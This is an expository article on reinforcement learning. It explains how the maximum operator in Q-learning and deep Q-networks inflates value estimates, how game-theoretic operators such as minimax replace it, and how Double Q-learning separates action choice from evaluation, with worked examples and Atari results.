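# Deep Q-networks and the max operator: overestimation bias and game-theoretic replacements for the maximum over actions

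## Q-learning, deep Q-networks and games: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards instead of from worked examples. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of its basic methods. The agent estimates how much reward each available action in each situation will eventually bring, and improves each estimate using the others. A deep Q-network, or DQN, computes these estimates with a neural network instead of storing them in a table. In every learning step of both versions, the agent takes the largest of its estimates for the situation it has just reached. This maximum is the right number to use if the estimates are exact and nobody else is acting. Neither condition holds for an agent that is still learning to play against an opponent, and researchers have proposed various rules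 that correct or replace the maximum, some of them borrowed from game theory.

### Decision processes and action values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability distribution over actions. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ.

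The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Suppose an agent in state A can stop for a reward of 1 or go on to state B for no immediate reward. In B it can turn left for a reward of 2 or right for no reward, and either turn ends the episode. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the agent always turns left in B, going on from A has an action value of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so going on is better than stopping. If it chooses left or right with equal probability, the expected reward in B is 1, so going on has a value of 0.9 and stopping is better. The value of going on therefore depends on the policy the agent follows in B.

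The optimal action values, Q⋆, are the ones that go with the best possible policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q⋆(s,a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′,a′) ],

where E is the average over the rewards r and next states s′ that can follow. An agent that knows Q⋆ needs no further planning. It can act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest value in each state.

### Q-learning

At the outset the agent knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities, so it cannot compute that average. Q-learning uses each step of experience as a sample of it. After taking a in s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent changes one entry of its table:

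Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ].

The expression in square brackets is the target, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the entry moves towards it. If the episode has ended, the target is r. Building the target for one estimate from other estimates is called bootstrapping.

In the earlier example, if every entry starts at zero and α = 0.5, a left turn in B raises Q(B,left) to 1. The next time the agent goes on from A, the target is 0.9 × 1, and Q(A,go on) rises from 0 to 0.45. If the agent has also tried stopping once, the entry for stopping is 0.5, so a greedy agent would now stop every time and never discover that going on is worth 1.8. Agents therefore explore, commonly with an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Q-learning is called an off-policy method because it estimates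 the values of the greedy policy from data generated by an exploring policy.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q⋆ with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The proof treats each past step as a card in a deck and builds an artificial decision process that replays the cards. The current table holds the exact optimal values of this artificial process, which approaches the real one as the deck grows. The theorem assumes a separate table entry for every state and action.

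### The deep Q-network

A table does not work when each state is a screen of pixels, because the agent will rarely see the same screen twice. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, so that experience with one screen also informs the estimates for similar ones. The network takes the last four frames of an Atari 2600 game, each reduced to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, and outputs one value for each of the game's 4 to 18 legal actions. A single pass through the network therefore gives all the values needed to take the maximum.

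Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared loss (y − Q(s,a;θ))², where y is the Q-learning target. The gradient step treats y as a constant. However, y is computed using a network that changes during training, whereas the targets in ordinary supervised learning are fixed before training begins.

Mnih and colleagues also gave the agent a replay buffer, which stores its most recent transitions (s,a,r,s′), and trained on random samples from it. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and random sampling reduces the correlation between training examples. Replay also dampens a feedback loop between the policy and its training data. If moving left has the highest estimated value, new data come mostly from the left of the screen, and if the estimates then favor moving right, the data shift to the right. The buffer's contents change more slowly because they come from many past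 versions of the policy. Replay requires an off-policy method because older weights chose the stored actions.

The 2013 algorithm computed its targets with the current weights. A 2015 version added a target network, an older copy of the Q-network with weights θ⁻. The target in this version, in the notation of van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, is

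y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻).

The full algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Take a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest Q(s,a;θ).
2. Store the transition (s,a,r,s′) in the replay buffer.
3. Draw a random batch of stored transitions (32 in the 2013 experiments) and compute y for each with the target network.
4. Change θ by one gradient step on the squared loss.
5. Every τ steps, copy θ into θ⁻.

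Even without the target network, the 2013 agent outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three, using the same architecture and settings for every game. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so the network's action values measure discounted scoring events regardless of how many points each is worth.

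### The maximum as one backup operator among many

In the DQN target, r and γ belong to the task. What a designer can change is the rule that turns the next state's action values into a single number. This rule is the backup operator, and with the symbol ⊗ for it the target becomes

y = r + γ ⊗ Q(s′,·).

For Q-learning and DQN, ⊗ is the maximum. In the example, where the true values in B are 2 and 0, the maximum gives a target of 1.8 for going on from A, the mean gives 0.9 and the minimum gives 0, so only an agent that uses the maximum learns to go on. The maximum gives the correct target if the agent will choose well in B, the mean if it will choose at random, and the minimum if an opponent will choose in B. Choosing a backup operator therefore means making an assumption about who acts next and how. Some algorithms apply the operator to more than one set of estimates, or to a table with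 an entry for each pair of moves by two players, but the form of the target stays the same.

Which operators are safe to use? Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, answered this for the tabular case. The condition is that ⊗ be a non-expansion: for any two lists of action values f and g,

|⊗f − ⊗g| ≤ maxₐ |f(a) − g(a)|.

In words, the outputs never differ by more than the largest difference between the inputs. The maximum has this property. If f and g differ by at most d on every action, then the best action under f is worth at least max f − d under g, so max g is at least max f − d, and the same argument works with f and g exchanged. The minimum, mean and median also have the property. A Boltzmann average, which weights each action by an exponential function of its value, does not, because changing the values also changes the weights.

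The usefulness of the condition appears when one updates the whole table at once, replacing every entry by its expected target. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d, and update both:

- The rewards are the same in both tables and cancel when one subtracts.
- At each possible next state the two outputs of ⊗ differ by at most d, by the non-expansion property.
- Averaging over next states cannot increase that difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd.

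Such an update is a contraction with factor γ. It has only one fixed point, meaning a table that it leaves unchanged, because if there were two, the update would have to shrink the distance between them while leaving both in place. Repeated updates approach this table from any starting table. With γ = 0.9, twenty-two updates bring the largest error below a tenth of its original size. Littman and Szepesvári also proved that the version that learns from single sampled steps converges with probability 1, under conditions much like those of Watkins and Dayan.

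The theorem guarantees that the table converges to a unique set of values, but the choice of operator determines whether those are the values wanted. The mean is a non-expansion, like the maximum, so the table converges just as reliably with it, but to the values of an agent that always acts at random.

The guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table. Updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged, but a gradient step changes weights shared by all states, including the next states used to compute the targets. Fitting the network also adds an operation after each update, and a least-squares fit can increase the largest error by more than γ reduces it. This danger was known well before DQN, and Mnih and colleagues cite earlier results in which Q-learning with nonlinear approximators diverged. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still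 lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting among the field's weaknesses. For DQN and related methods, the contraction result is therefore a reason to prefer some operators to others, but the rest of the evidence has to come from experiments.

### When someone else also acts

An MDP has only one decision-maker. Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that other agents can appear in an MDP only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as stochastic games, remove this restriction by letting rewards and next states depend on the actions of all the players. In the two-player zero-sum case, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single reward function is enough. The agent tries to maximize the total reward, and the opponent tries to minimize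 it. The action value becomes Q(s,a,o), the value of playing a in state s while the opponent plays o.

For a given state, these values form a table with a row for each action of the agent and a column for each action of the opponent. This table is the stage game of that state. Its payoffs include all later rewards, so a player who plays the one-shot game well in every state also plays the long game well.

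The standard small example is matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and reveal them together. The agent wins if the coins match and the opponent wins if they differ. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Agent shows tails | −1 | +1 |

Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who expects it. The way out is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. If the agent shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The worse of the two is −|2p − 1|, which is greatest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0. By the same reasoning the opponent can hold the agent to 0 by mixing evenly. The two even mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The value of the game is 0: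 the payoff that the maximising player can guarantee, and equally the least to which the opponent can hold that player. For a general stage game it is

val Q(s,·,·) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s,a,o),

where π ranges over the agent's mixed strategies. A linear programme computes it.

In the same game, an agent that shows heads 70 per cent of the time loses 0.4 a round on average to an opponent who always shows tails, whereas at equilibrium its average loss would be zero. Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a fixed policy than under equilibrium play, so this agent's exploitability is 0.4.

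The operator depends on whether the players move simultaneously. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023) deals mainly with alternating games, in which the adversary sees the agent's action before replying. Randomizing over actions then doesn't help the agent, so the operator is the maximum over a of the minimum over o. In matching pennies played this way, the agent has to show its coin first, so the game is worth −1 to it.

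The value of a game can serve as a backup operator, and it is a non-expansion. If each payoff changes by at most d, the amount that any given mixed strategy guarantees also changes by at most d, and so does the largest such amount, which is the game's value. Littman and Szepesvári's theorem therefore covers two-player zero-sum Markov games as well as MDPs. Minimax Q-learning is Q-learning with this operator in place of the maximum.

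John Nash showed in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium. But games with more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the game then has no single value. Players who learn are also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no learning dynamics satisfying a minimal set of requirements can lead to Nash equilibrium in every game.

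### Two separate faults of the maximum

Taking the maximum over noisy value estimates tends to give too high a value. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent estimates them at 0.3 and −0.3. The errors average to zero, but the maximum is 0.3. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this problem to using the same estimates both to select an action and to evaluate it, since an action with a positive error is more likely to be selected. The resulting upward error, averaged over the noise, is the maximisation bias. Overestimation is the broader term for any estimate that exceeds the actual return of the policy it describes.

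The other fault is strategic, and it occurs even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose a DQN agent plays matching pennies against someone who has so far shown heads 60 per cent of the time. The network has outputs only for the agent's own actions, so it treats the opponent as part of the environment. Against that record, heads is worth exactly 0.2 and tails −0.2, so the maximum is 0.2 and an agent that acts on it shows heads every time. An opponent who notices this will win every round. The value of the game is 0, but the estimate would stay at 0.2 with more data on the same opponent.

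Correcting one fault does not necessarily correct the other. Even if the estimates had no noise, the target would still leave out the opponent's reply. An agent that solves the stage game accounts for that reply, but the payoffs it uses are still noisy estimates.

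## DQN on Atari: how the maximum inflates value estimates

A DQN's targets can be too high on average even if its estimates are not. Let Q̂(a) be the estimated value of action a in some state, and suppose each estimate is right on average. Whatever the errors happen to be, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action b, so its average is at least the average of Q̂(b). This holds for every b, including the best action, and therefore

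E[ maxₐ Q̂(a) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ Q̂(a) ].

The difference between the two sides is the maximisation bias. Rawat derives the same result from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, and the average output of a convex function is never below its output at the average input. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5. The two sides are equal only if the best action has the highest estimate every time.

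Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every project's estimate is unbiased, someone who picks the project with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. With three equally good alternatives and errors drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected shortfall is 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to that paper, give 0.54 for true values one unit apart and 0.07 for true values three units apart.

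Disappointment compares the winning estimate with the true value of the alternative that won, whereas the maximisation bias compares it with the best true value available. At a spacing of one unit, the bias accounts for about 0.22 of the disappointment, and the other 0.32 comes from picking an inferior alternative 27 per cent of the time. For a DQN, disappointment corresponds to overestimation, because the actual return comes from a policy chosen using the faulty estimates.

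### How large the bias is

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis of the effect in Q-learning. They assumed that each estimate equals the correct value plus an independent error, spread uniformly over the interval from −ε to ε. If all m actions in the next state are equally good, the target is too high on average by

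γ ε (m − 1)/(m + 1).

To prove this, we rescale each error to a number between 0 and 1 by adding ε and dividing by 2ε. All m rescaled errors lie below u with probability uᵐ, so the largest exceeds u with probability 1 − uᵐ. Because the largest rescaled error lies between 0 and 1, its average is the integral of this probability from u = 0 to u = 1, which is 1 − 1/(m + 1), or m/(m + 1). Undoing the rescaling gives 2εm/(m + 1) − ε = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), and the discount factor γ in the target multiplies this result.

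With ε = 1, the mean maximum is 3/5 (0.6) for four actions and 17/19 (about 0.89) for 18 actions, the most that an Atari game offers. The mean maximum can never exceed ε because no single error exceeds ε.

Gaussian errors have no such ceiling. *QSIM* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, gives an upper bound of σ√(2 ln M) on the expected overestimation for M equally good options and errors with standard deviation σ. The bound grows slowly with M, but M grows quickly with the number of agents when the maximum is taken over joint actions. One agent with 18 actions has a bound of 2.4σ, while two such agents have 324 joint actions and a bound of 3.4σ.

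The bias is largest when all actions have equal true values. Thrun and Schwartz showed that it otherwise lies between zero and the value given by their formula, and that it vanishes if the best action is so far ahead that its range of error does not overlap the next one's. They therefore expected nearly the full bias in navigation, where many small movements lead to places of about equal merit, and much less in games where few moves are good. Rawat's simulations with Gaussian errors, using 400,000 draws per case, also show the bias falling sharply once one action is clearly best. Atari probably resembles navigation more than chess, because a DQN's action lasts four frames, a fifteenth of a second, and the joystick's direction over so short a time often makes little difference.

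### How bootstrapping compounds it

An inflated target raises an estimate, which then enters other targets. Take a task in which every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and give each state four actions. Suppose the estimates are already too high by x on average, and each backup adds fresh errors between −1 and 1. The next targets will be too high by γ(x + 0.6). Growth stops when x = γ(x + 0.6). Writing b for the mean maximum, here 0.6, the limit is

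x = γb/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the discount factor DQN uses on Atari, the inflation in the value estimates is 0.594 after one round of backups, 5.7 after ten and 37.7 after a hundred. It approaches 59.4 as the backups continue.

| Actions | Mean maximum b | Limit for γ = 0.9 | Limit for γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 33.0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 5.4 | 59.4 |
| 18 | 0.89 | 8.1 | 88.6 |

These are large numbers for a DQN. Its training rewards lie between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no true value can exceed 100.

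The calculation assumes that every backup adds new errors. In a table with shrinking learning rates, the errors average out, so Q-learning converges to the optimal values despite the maximum, as Watkins and Dayan proved. A network trained at a constant learning rate on changing data keeps producing new errors. Their size is unknown in advance and need not be 1, so the useful result is the factor γ/(1 − γ), which multiplies whatever bias each backup adds.

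*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) directly tests how noise affects value estimates by adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to the next state's values each time the learner computes a target. Q-learning's estimates settled above the optimal values. The noise had little effect on SARSA, a related method whose target in this experiment averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the largest value.

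Thrun and Schwartz worked out what compounding does to an agent that has to reach a goal. The only reward is 1, on entering the goal, so correct values fall by a factor γ with each step away from it, and the agent finds its way by moving towards higher values. Let every backup add a bias c before discounting. A state k steps from the goal then has the value

γᵏ + c(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ).

The γᵏ term falls with distance from the goal, while the sum rises. If γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), the sum rises faster than the γᵏ term falls, so states farther from the goal get higher value estimates. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is 0.067 and the threshold is 0.9375. A discount factor of 0.95, modest by current standards, would already make the agent prefer to stay away from the goal.

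A small bias in even a single backup can reverse the order of neighbouring states far from the goal, because their values differ very little. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that on an optimal path of 60 steps, with five actions available at each step, the errors must stay below 0.0094, less than one per cent of the goal reward, whatever the discount factor.

Thrun and Schwartz then trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle to a goal, using six kinds of function approximator. Even the best one failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One network with linear outputs often produced values that were too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1. The theory assumes independent errors, and they acknowledged that a real approximator's errors are generally not independent. But the failure at high discount factors still matches the theory's prediction.

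Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, found the same dependence on γ in a DQN trained on CartPole. In this task, the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, up to 200 steps. With γ = 0.999, the best possible value at the start is about 181, and the network's estimate was too high by 1,459. The time limit is not part of the network's input, but this could explain only part of the excess, because even balancing the pole forever would be worth only 1,000. With γ = 0.97, the best possible value is about 34, and the estimate was too high by 3.5. The agent played equally well with either setting.

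Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.97 makes the factor γ/(1 − γ) about 31 times smaller, but the measured excess fell by a factor of about 420. Compounding of fixed-size errors therefore explains only part of the drop. Fitting errors probably also grow with the values. Lowering γ is not a general solution, because it gives distant rewards less weight, and Wagenbach and Sabatelli warn that Q-learning may then miss the best policy.

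### Errors without noise

Random rewards are one source of error. In a small grid world where most steps gave a reward of either −12 or 10 at random, Wagenbach and Sabatelli found that tabular Q-learning valued the starting square at about 14.75, although its correct value was 0.36. Atari games, as Mnih and colleagues set them up, are deterministic, so random rewards do not cause error there.

Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that it need not. They proved a lower bound that involves no randomness and no assumption of independence. It applies to a single set of estimates for a state with m ≥ 2 actions, under three conditions:

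- All the actions have the same true optimal value V.
- The errors sum to zero, so the estimates are correct on the whole.
- The mean squared error is C, with C > 0.

The largest estimate is then at least V + √(C/(m − 1)).

To see why, let d = √(C/(m − 1)) and suppose that every error is below d. The errors sum to zero and are not all zero, so some are negative, and the number n of nonnegative errors is at most m − 1. These n errors sum to less than nd, so the absolute values of the negative errors also sum to less than nd. The sum of the squares of positive numbers is at most the square of their sum, so the squares of the negative errors sum to less than n²d². The squares of the nonnegative errors sum to less than nd². All the squares together therefore sum to less than n(n + 1)d², which is at most (m − 1)md² = mC. But the mean squared error is C, so the squares sum to exactly mC. This contradiction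 shows that at least one error is d or more.

With four actions and C = 1/3, errors of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and −1 meet the conditions, and their maximum equals the lower bound. The bound falls as the number of actions grows, even though the typical bias rises, because the bound describes the most favourable case, in which one large negative error balances many small positive ones.

A demonstration with polynomials shows where errors come from when there is no noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues used a problem with ten actions and one continuous state variable s. In every state, all ten actions have the same true value, which is sin(s) in one version and 2exp(−s²) in two others. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at eleven of the thirteen integers from −6 to 6. They left out −5 and −4 for one action, −4 and −3 for the next, and so on.

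The ten curves should be identical, but they diverge around the gaps in their data. Where some curves are too low, others tend to be too high, and the maximum takes the highest curve at each state, so it lies above the true value almost everywhere. A polynomial of degree 6 is not flexible enough to pass through its own sample points. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit them but is less accurate between them, and the overestimation is larger. Since the more flexible approximator does worse in this example, a larger network does not by itself fix overestimation if it has been trained on only some of the states.

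### Measuring the inflation on Atari

To test whether DQN overestimates action values in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained it on the 49 Atari games used for the 2015 version, with the same settings and 200 million frames per game. At regular intervals, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the largest action value over the states it visited. This average is the network's estimate of future discounted reward. After training, they ran the best policy the agent had learned, computed the actual discounted return from each visited state, and averaged these returns. If the network were unbiased, its estimate would match the average actual return by the end of training.

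DQN overestimated its return in all 49 games, by amounts that varied widely. Comparing its estimates with the return it earned may understate the error in some games, because that return comes from the best policy found during training. If play has deteriorated since, the current policy earns less.

Asterix and Wizard of Wor were the most extreme of the published examples. The value estimates grew so large that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose. The timing alone does not show that overestimation lowered the scores, because Q-learning with function approximation can diverge for other reasons, and a failing policy could itself disturb the estimates. A comparison with Double DQN is better evidence, because Double DQN changes only how the target values the chosen action. With the same settings, its estimates were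 closer to the returns it earned, and its learning was much more stable in both games. This makes the bias a likely cause of the falling scores, though it does not show that every reduction in bias improves play.

More recently, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured overestimation on 57 games by averaging the difference between each predicted value and the return that followed. Even Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their results also weaken any simple link between bias and score, because several changes to their algorithm reduced overestimation further without improving play, and some made play worse.

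### Why uneven inflation does the damage

A greedy agent uses its action values only to rank actions. If every estimate were too high by 50, neither the ranking nor the agent's behaviour would change. Pong comes close to this harmless case, because DQN learned to play it optimally while slightly overestimating its returns.

The inflation usually varies between states, depending on how many actions a state has, how close their values are, how well the network fits that region and how many backups separate the state from the end of the episode. Suppose an agent can stop for a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or enter a state with four actions that are all worth 0. With errors between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the average target for entering is 0.594. The agent therefore learns to enter the worthless state instead of taking the 0.5, even though its estimates for the four actions are right on average.

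Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has a well-known example of this overestimation. From the starting state, a right turn ends the episode with no reward. A left turn leads to a second state, where every action ends the episode with a random reward that averages slightly below zero. Turning right is better, but the largest of several noisy averages in the second state is often positive, so Q-learning turns left far too often at first. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) includes a rerun of this example, in which Q-learning again overestimated substantially.

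Bootstrapping then spreads the overestimate from a state to the states that lead to it, and to the states before those, until the estimates give the wrong relative values across a large part of the task.

Some exploration methods also raise values deliberately, on the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. They add a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as experience accumulates. The maximisation bias does not depend on what the agent still needs to learn. It arises during updates from whichever errors happen to be positive, and it can inflate the values of actions that the agent has taken thousands of times. Thrun and Schwartz already observed that it can prevent an agent from learning the best policy, whereas a well-designed bonus helps to find it. The bias does help in some environments, because an accidental overestimate can lead an agent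 to try something useful.

### Why positive errors last longer

The bounds above give the size of the bias but not how long it persists. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, studied this for the tabular algorithm by following positive and negative errors separately. Write e(s,a) for the error Q(s,a) − Q⋆(s,a), and a⋆ for an optimal action in state s. The error in the maximum lies between two limits:

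e(s,a⋆) ≤ maxₐ Q(s,a) − maxₐ Q⋆(s,a) ≤ maxₐ e(s,a).

The lower limit holds because the maximum is never below the estimate for a⋆. The upper limit holds because no estimate can exceed the best true value by more than the largest error. The maximum can therefore be too low only if the estimate for every optimal action is too low, but a single overestimated action, even a bad one, can make it too high.

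Lee turned these limits into convergence rates for Q-learning with a constant learning rate α. One fixed optimal policy is enough to bound the negative errors. The bound on positive errors must cover every policy, and switching between policies at each step, because any overestimated action might supply the next maximum. The guaranteed rate for positive errors is never faster than for negative errors, and in some problems it is slower.

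One of Lee's examples has a single state, two actions that both lead back to it, and γ = 0.9. There are no rewards, so both actions are worth 0. The learner updates action 1 in 90 per cent of steps and action 2 in 10 per cent. Negative errors are guaranteed to shrink by a factor of 1 − 0.09α per step, and positive errors by a factor of 1 − 0.01α.

Lee started the estimates for actions 1 and 2 with errors of −20 and +1, and set α = 0.05. Action 2 always has the higher estimate, so that estimate is used in every target, including its own. With average updates, action 2's error takes almost 1,400 steps to halve. Action 1's error is gone after about 70 steps, because each update pulls its estimate towards action 2's positive value. After that, action 1 is overestimated as well.

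Much of this contrast arises because the learner rarely updates action 2. If the two starting errors were swapped, the positive error would shrink by a factor of 1 − 0.09α per step and the negative one by roughly 1 − 0.1α, which is nearly the same. Lee also points out that the results are upper bounds and do not prove that Q-learning's errors are positive on average in every problem. In ten runs of Sutton and Barto's example, however, the positive errors stayed larger for longer.

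### When a reward feeds its own estimate

The maximum can push a DQN's values up even without picking out random errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a feedback loop that depends on both the maximum and how the network generalises. A DQN processes the screen in layers that all actions share, then computes each action's value with separate output weights. Two similar screens therefore tend to get similar values for the same action.

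Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a positive reward and arrives in a similar state s′. The loop has three stages:

1. The reward raises Q(s,a), and because the two screens look alike, the same update also raises Q(s′,a).
2. Action a now tends to have the highest value in s′, so the maximum selects it.
3. The next target for Q(s,a) contains the raised value of Q(s′,a), and the estimate rises again.

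If the agent replays this transition repeatedly and the two values rise together, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the reward r at every step forever. For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100, even if the agent can collect the reward only once. The full effect requires the maximum, since a mean over 18 actions would pass on only an eighteenth of the rise in Q(s′,a). But the network's generalisation starts the rise, which would occur even without random error.

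Chen and colleagues looked for the loop in the game Alien, which has 18 actions. In each training batch of 32 transitions, they counted how often the highest-valued action in the next state was the action the agent had just taken. The count was consistently higher than the average of about 1.8 expected if the two were unrelated and all actions were equally likely. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because a competent player often holds the joystick in one direction for many frames, with or without a reward.

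A more direct test prevented the target from reusing the same action after a positive reward. This clearly improved scores on Alien. It made less difference on Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout, and in some cases the unrestricted version did slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that Alien's frequent rewards strengthen the loop more, and that in games with sparser rewards some self-reinforcement may boost a weak learning signal. The restriction also has a drawback, since repeating the action is sometimes correct.

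*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) gives further evidence that the network contributes to the inflation. The task was a changing version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The state is only position and velocity, so a plot can show the entire value surface. DQN's estimates rose drastically around the goal, and weight decay, which penalises large network weights, did not prevent this. Double DQN reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. The overestimation disappeared when the network used a bounded activation function, which limits each unit's output, even though the target still contained the maximum.

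## Double DQN and Deep Double Q-learning: separating choice from evaluation

A learner can avoid the maximisation bias by keeping two sets of action-value estimates with unrelated errors. It chooses an action using one set and takes that action's value from the other. Van Hasselt applied this procedure, called the double estimator, to Q-learning in *Double Q-learning* (2010).

### The double estimator

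Let A and B be two sets of unbiased estimates of the same true values Q(a), computed from separate samples. Let a* be the action with the highest estimate in A. The double estimator is B(a*).

B's samples played no part in choosing a*, so B's error for that action still averages zero. On average, B(a*) therefore equals the true value of whichever action A selects:

E[ B(a*) ] = E[ Q(a*) ] ≤ maxₐ Q(a).

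The inequality holds because no action is worth more than the best one. Van Hasselt proved that the two sides are equal only if A always selects a best action. This happens when all the actions are equally good, or when the best one is so far ahead that noise never makes A select another. In every other case the double estimator is too low on average.

Suppose the left action is worth 1, the right action is worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Estimator A then gives 2 or 0 for left and 1 or −1 for right. It picks the wrong action only when it gives 0 for left and 1 for right, which is one case in four. The double estimator therefore averages ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75, which is 0.25 too low. The maximum of A's estimates is 2, 2, 1 or 0 in the four cases, so it averages 1.25, which is 0.25 too high.

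| Gap g between the actions | Bias of the maximum | Bias of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

For gaps below 2, the two biases differ by 0.5. This difference is the disappointment of the optimizer's curse, and the double estimator removes all of it. Its remaining bias is the value lost by sometimes picking the worse action, which an unbiased evaluation of that action cannot recover. When the gap is 1.5, the plain maximum is more accurate than the double estimator.

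### Double Q-learning with tables

Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B. After each step the learner picks one of them at random to update. If it picks Q_A, the update is

Q_A(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_A(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) ],

where a* is the action with the highest value in Q_A(s′,·). If it picks Q_B, the tables swap roles. Each transition trains only one table, which keeps their sampling errors apart. The agent can still use everything it has learned when it acts, and in van Hasselt's experiments it followed an ε-greedy policy on the average of the two tables.

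Both tables converge to Q⋆ with probability 1, under conditions much like those for Q-learning. The proof uses the fact that the update of Q_A equals an ordinary Q-learning update plus the term αγ[Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s′,a*)]. If the difference between the two tables goes to zero, so does this term, and the convergence proof for Q-learning applies.

The two tables move closer together on average. Let D be the largest absolute difference between their entries, and let a* and b* be the best actions in s′ according to Q_A and Q_B respectively. On average, the updates move Q_B(s,a) − Q_A(s,a) towards γ[Q_A(s′,b*) − Q_B(s′,a*)]. Since a* is the best action in Q_A, Q_A(s′,b*) ≤ Q_A(s′,a*) ≤ Q_B(s′,a*) + D. The bracket is therefore at most D, and the same argument with the tables exchanged shows that it is at least −D. Multiplying by γ < 1 then shrinks the difference.

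Q-learning and Double Q-learning both converge in the limit, but at different speeds. One of van Hasselt's tests was roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and an option to walk away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. With γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning still valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 updates of each action. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced these estimates to about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much sooner and showed no significant underestimation.

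The other test was the grid world with random rewards that Wagenbach and Sabatelli later reused. Double Q-learning's policies earned clearly more reward per step there, but after 10,000 steps its value for the starting square was not much closer to the correct 0.36 than Q-learning's was.

### Getting stuck below the best value

The double estimator's downward bias is often small in a single target. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, studied what happens when the biased estimates are used to compute later targets. They used Thrun and Schwartz's model of independent random errors and, for simplicity, had both estimates share one target.

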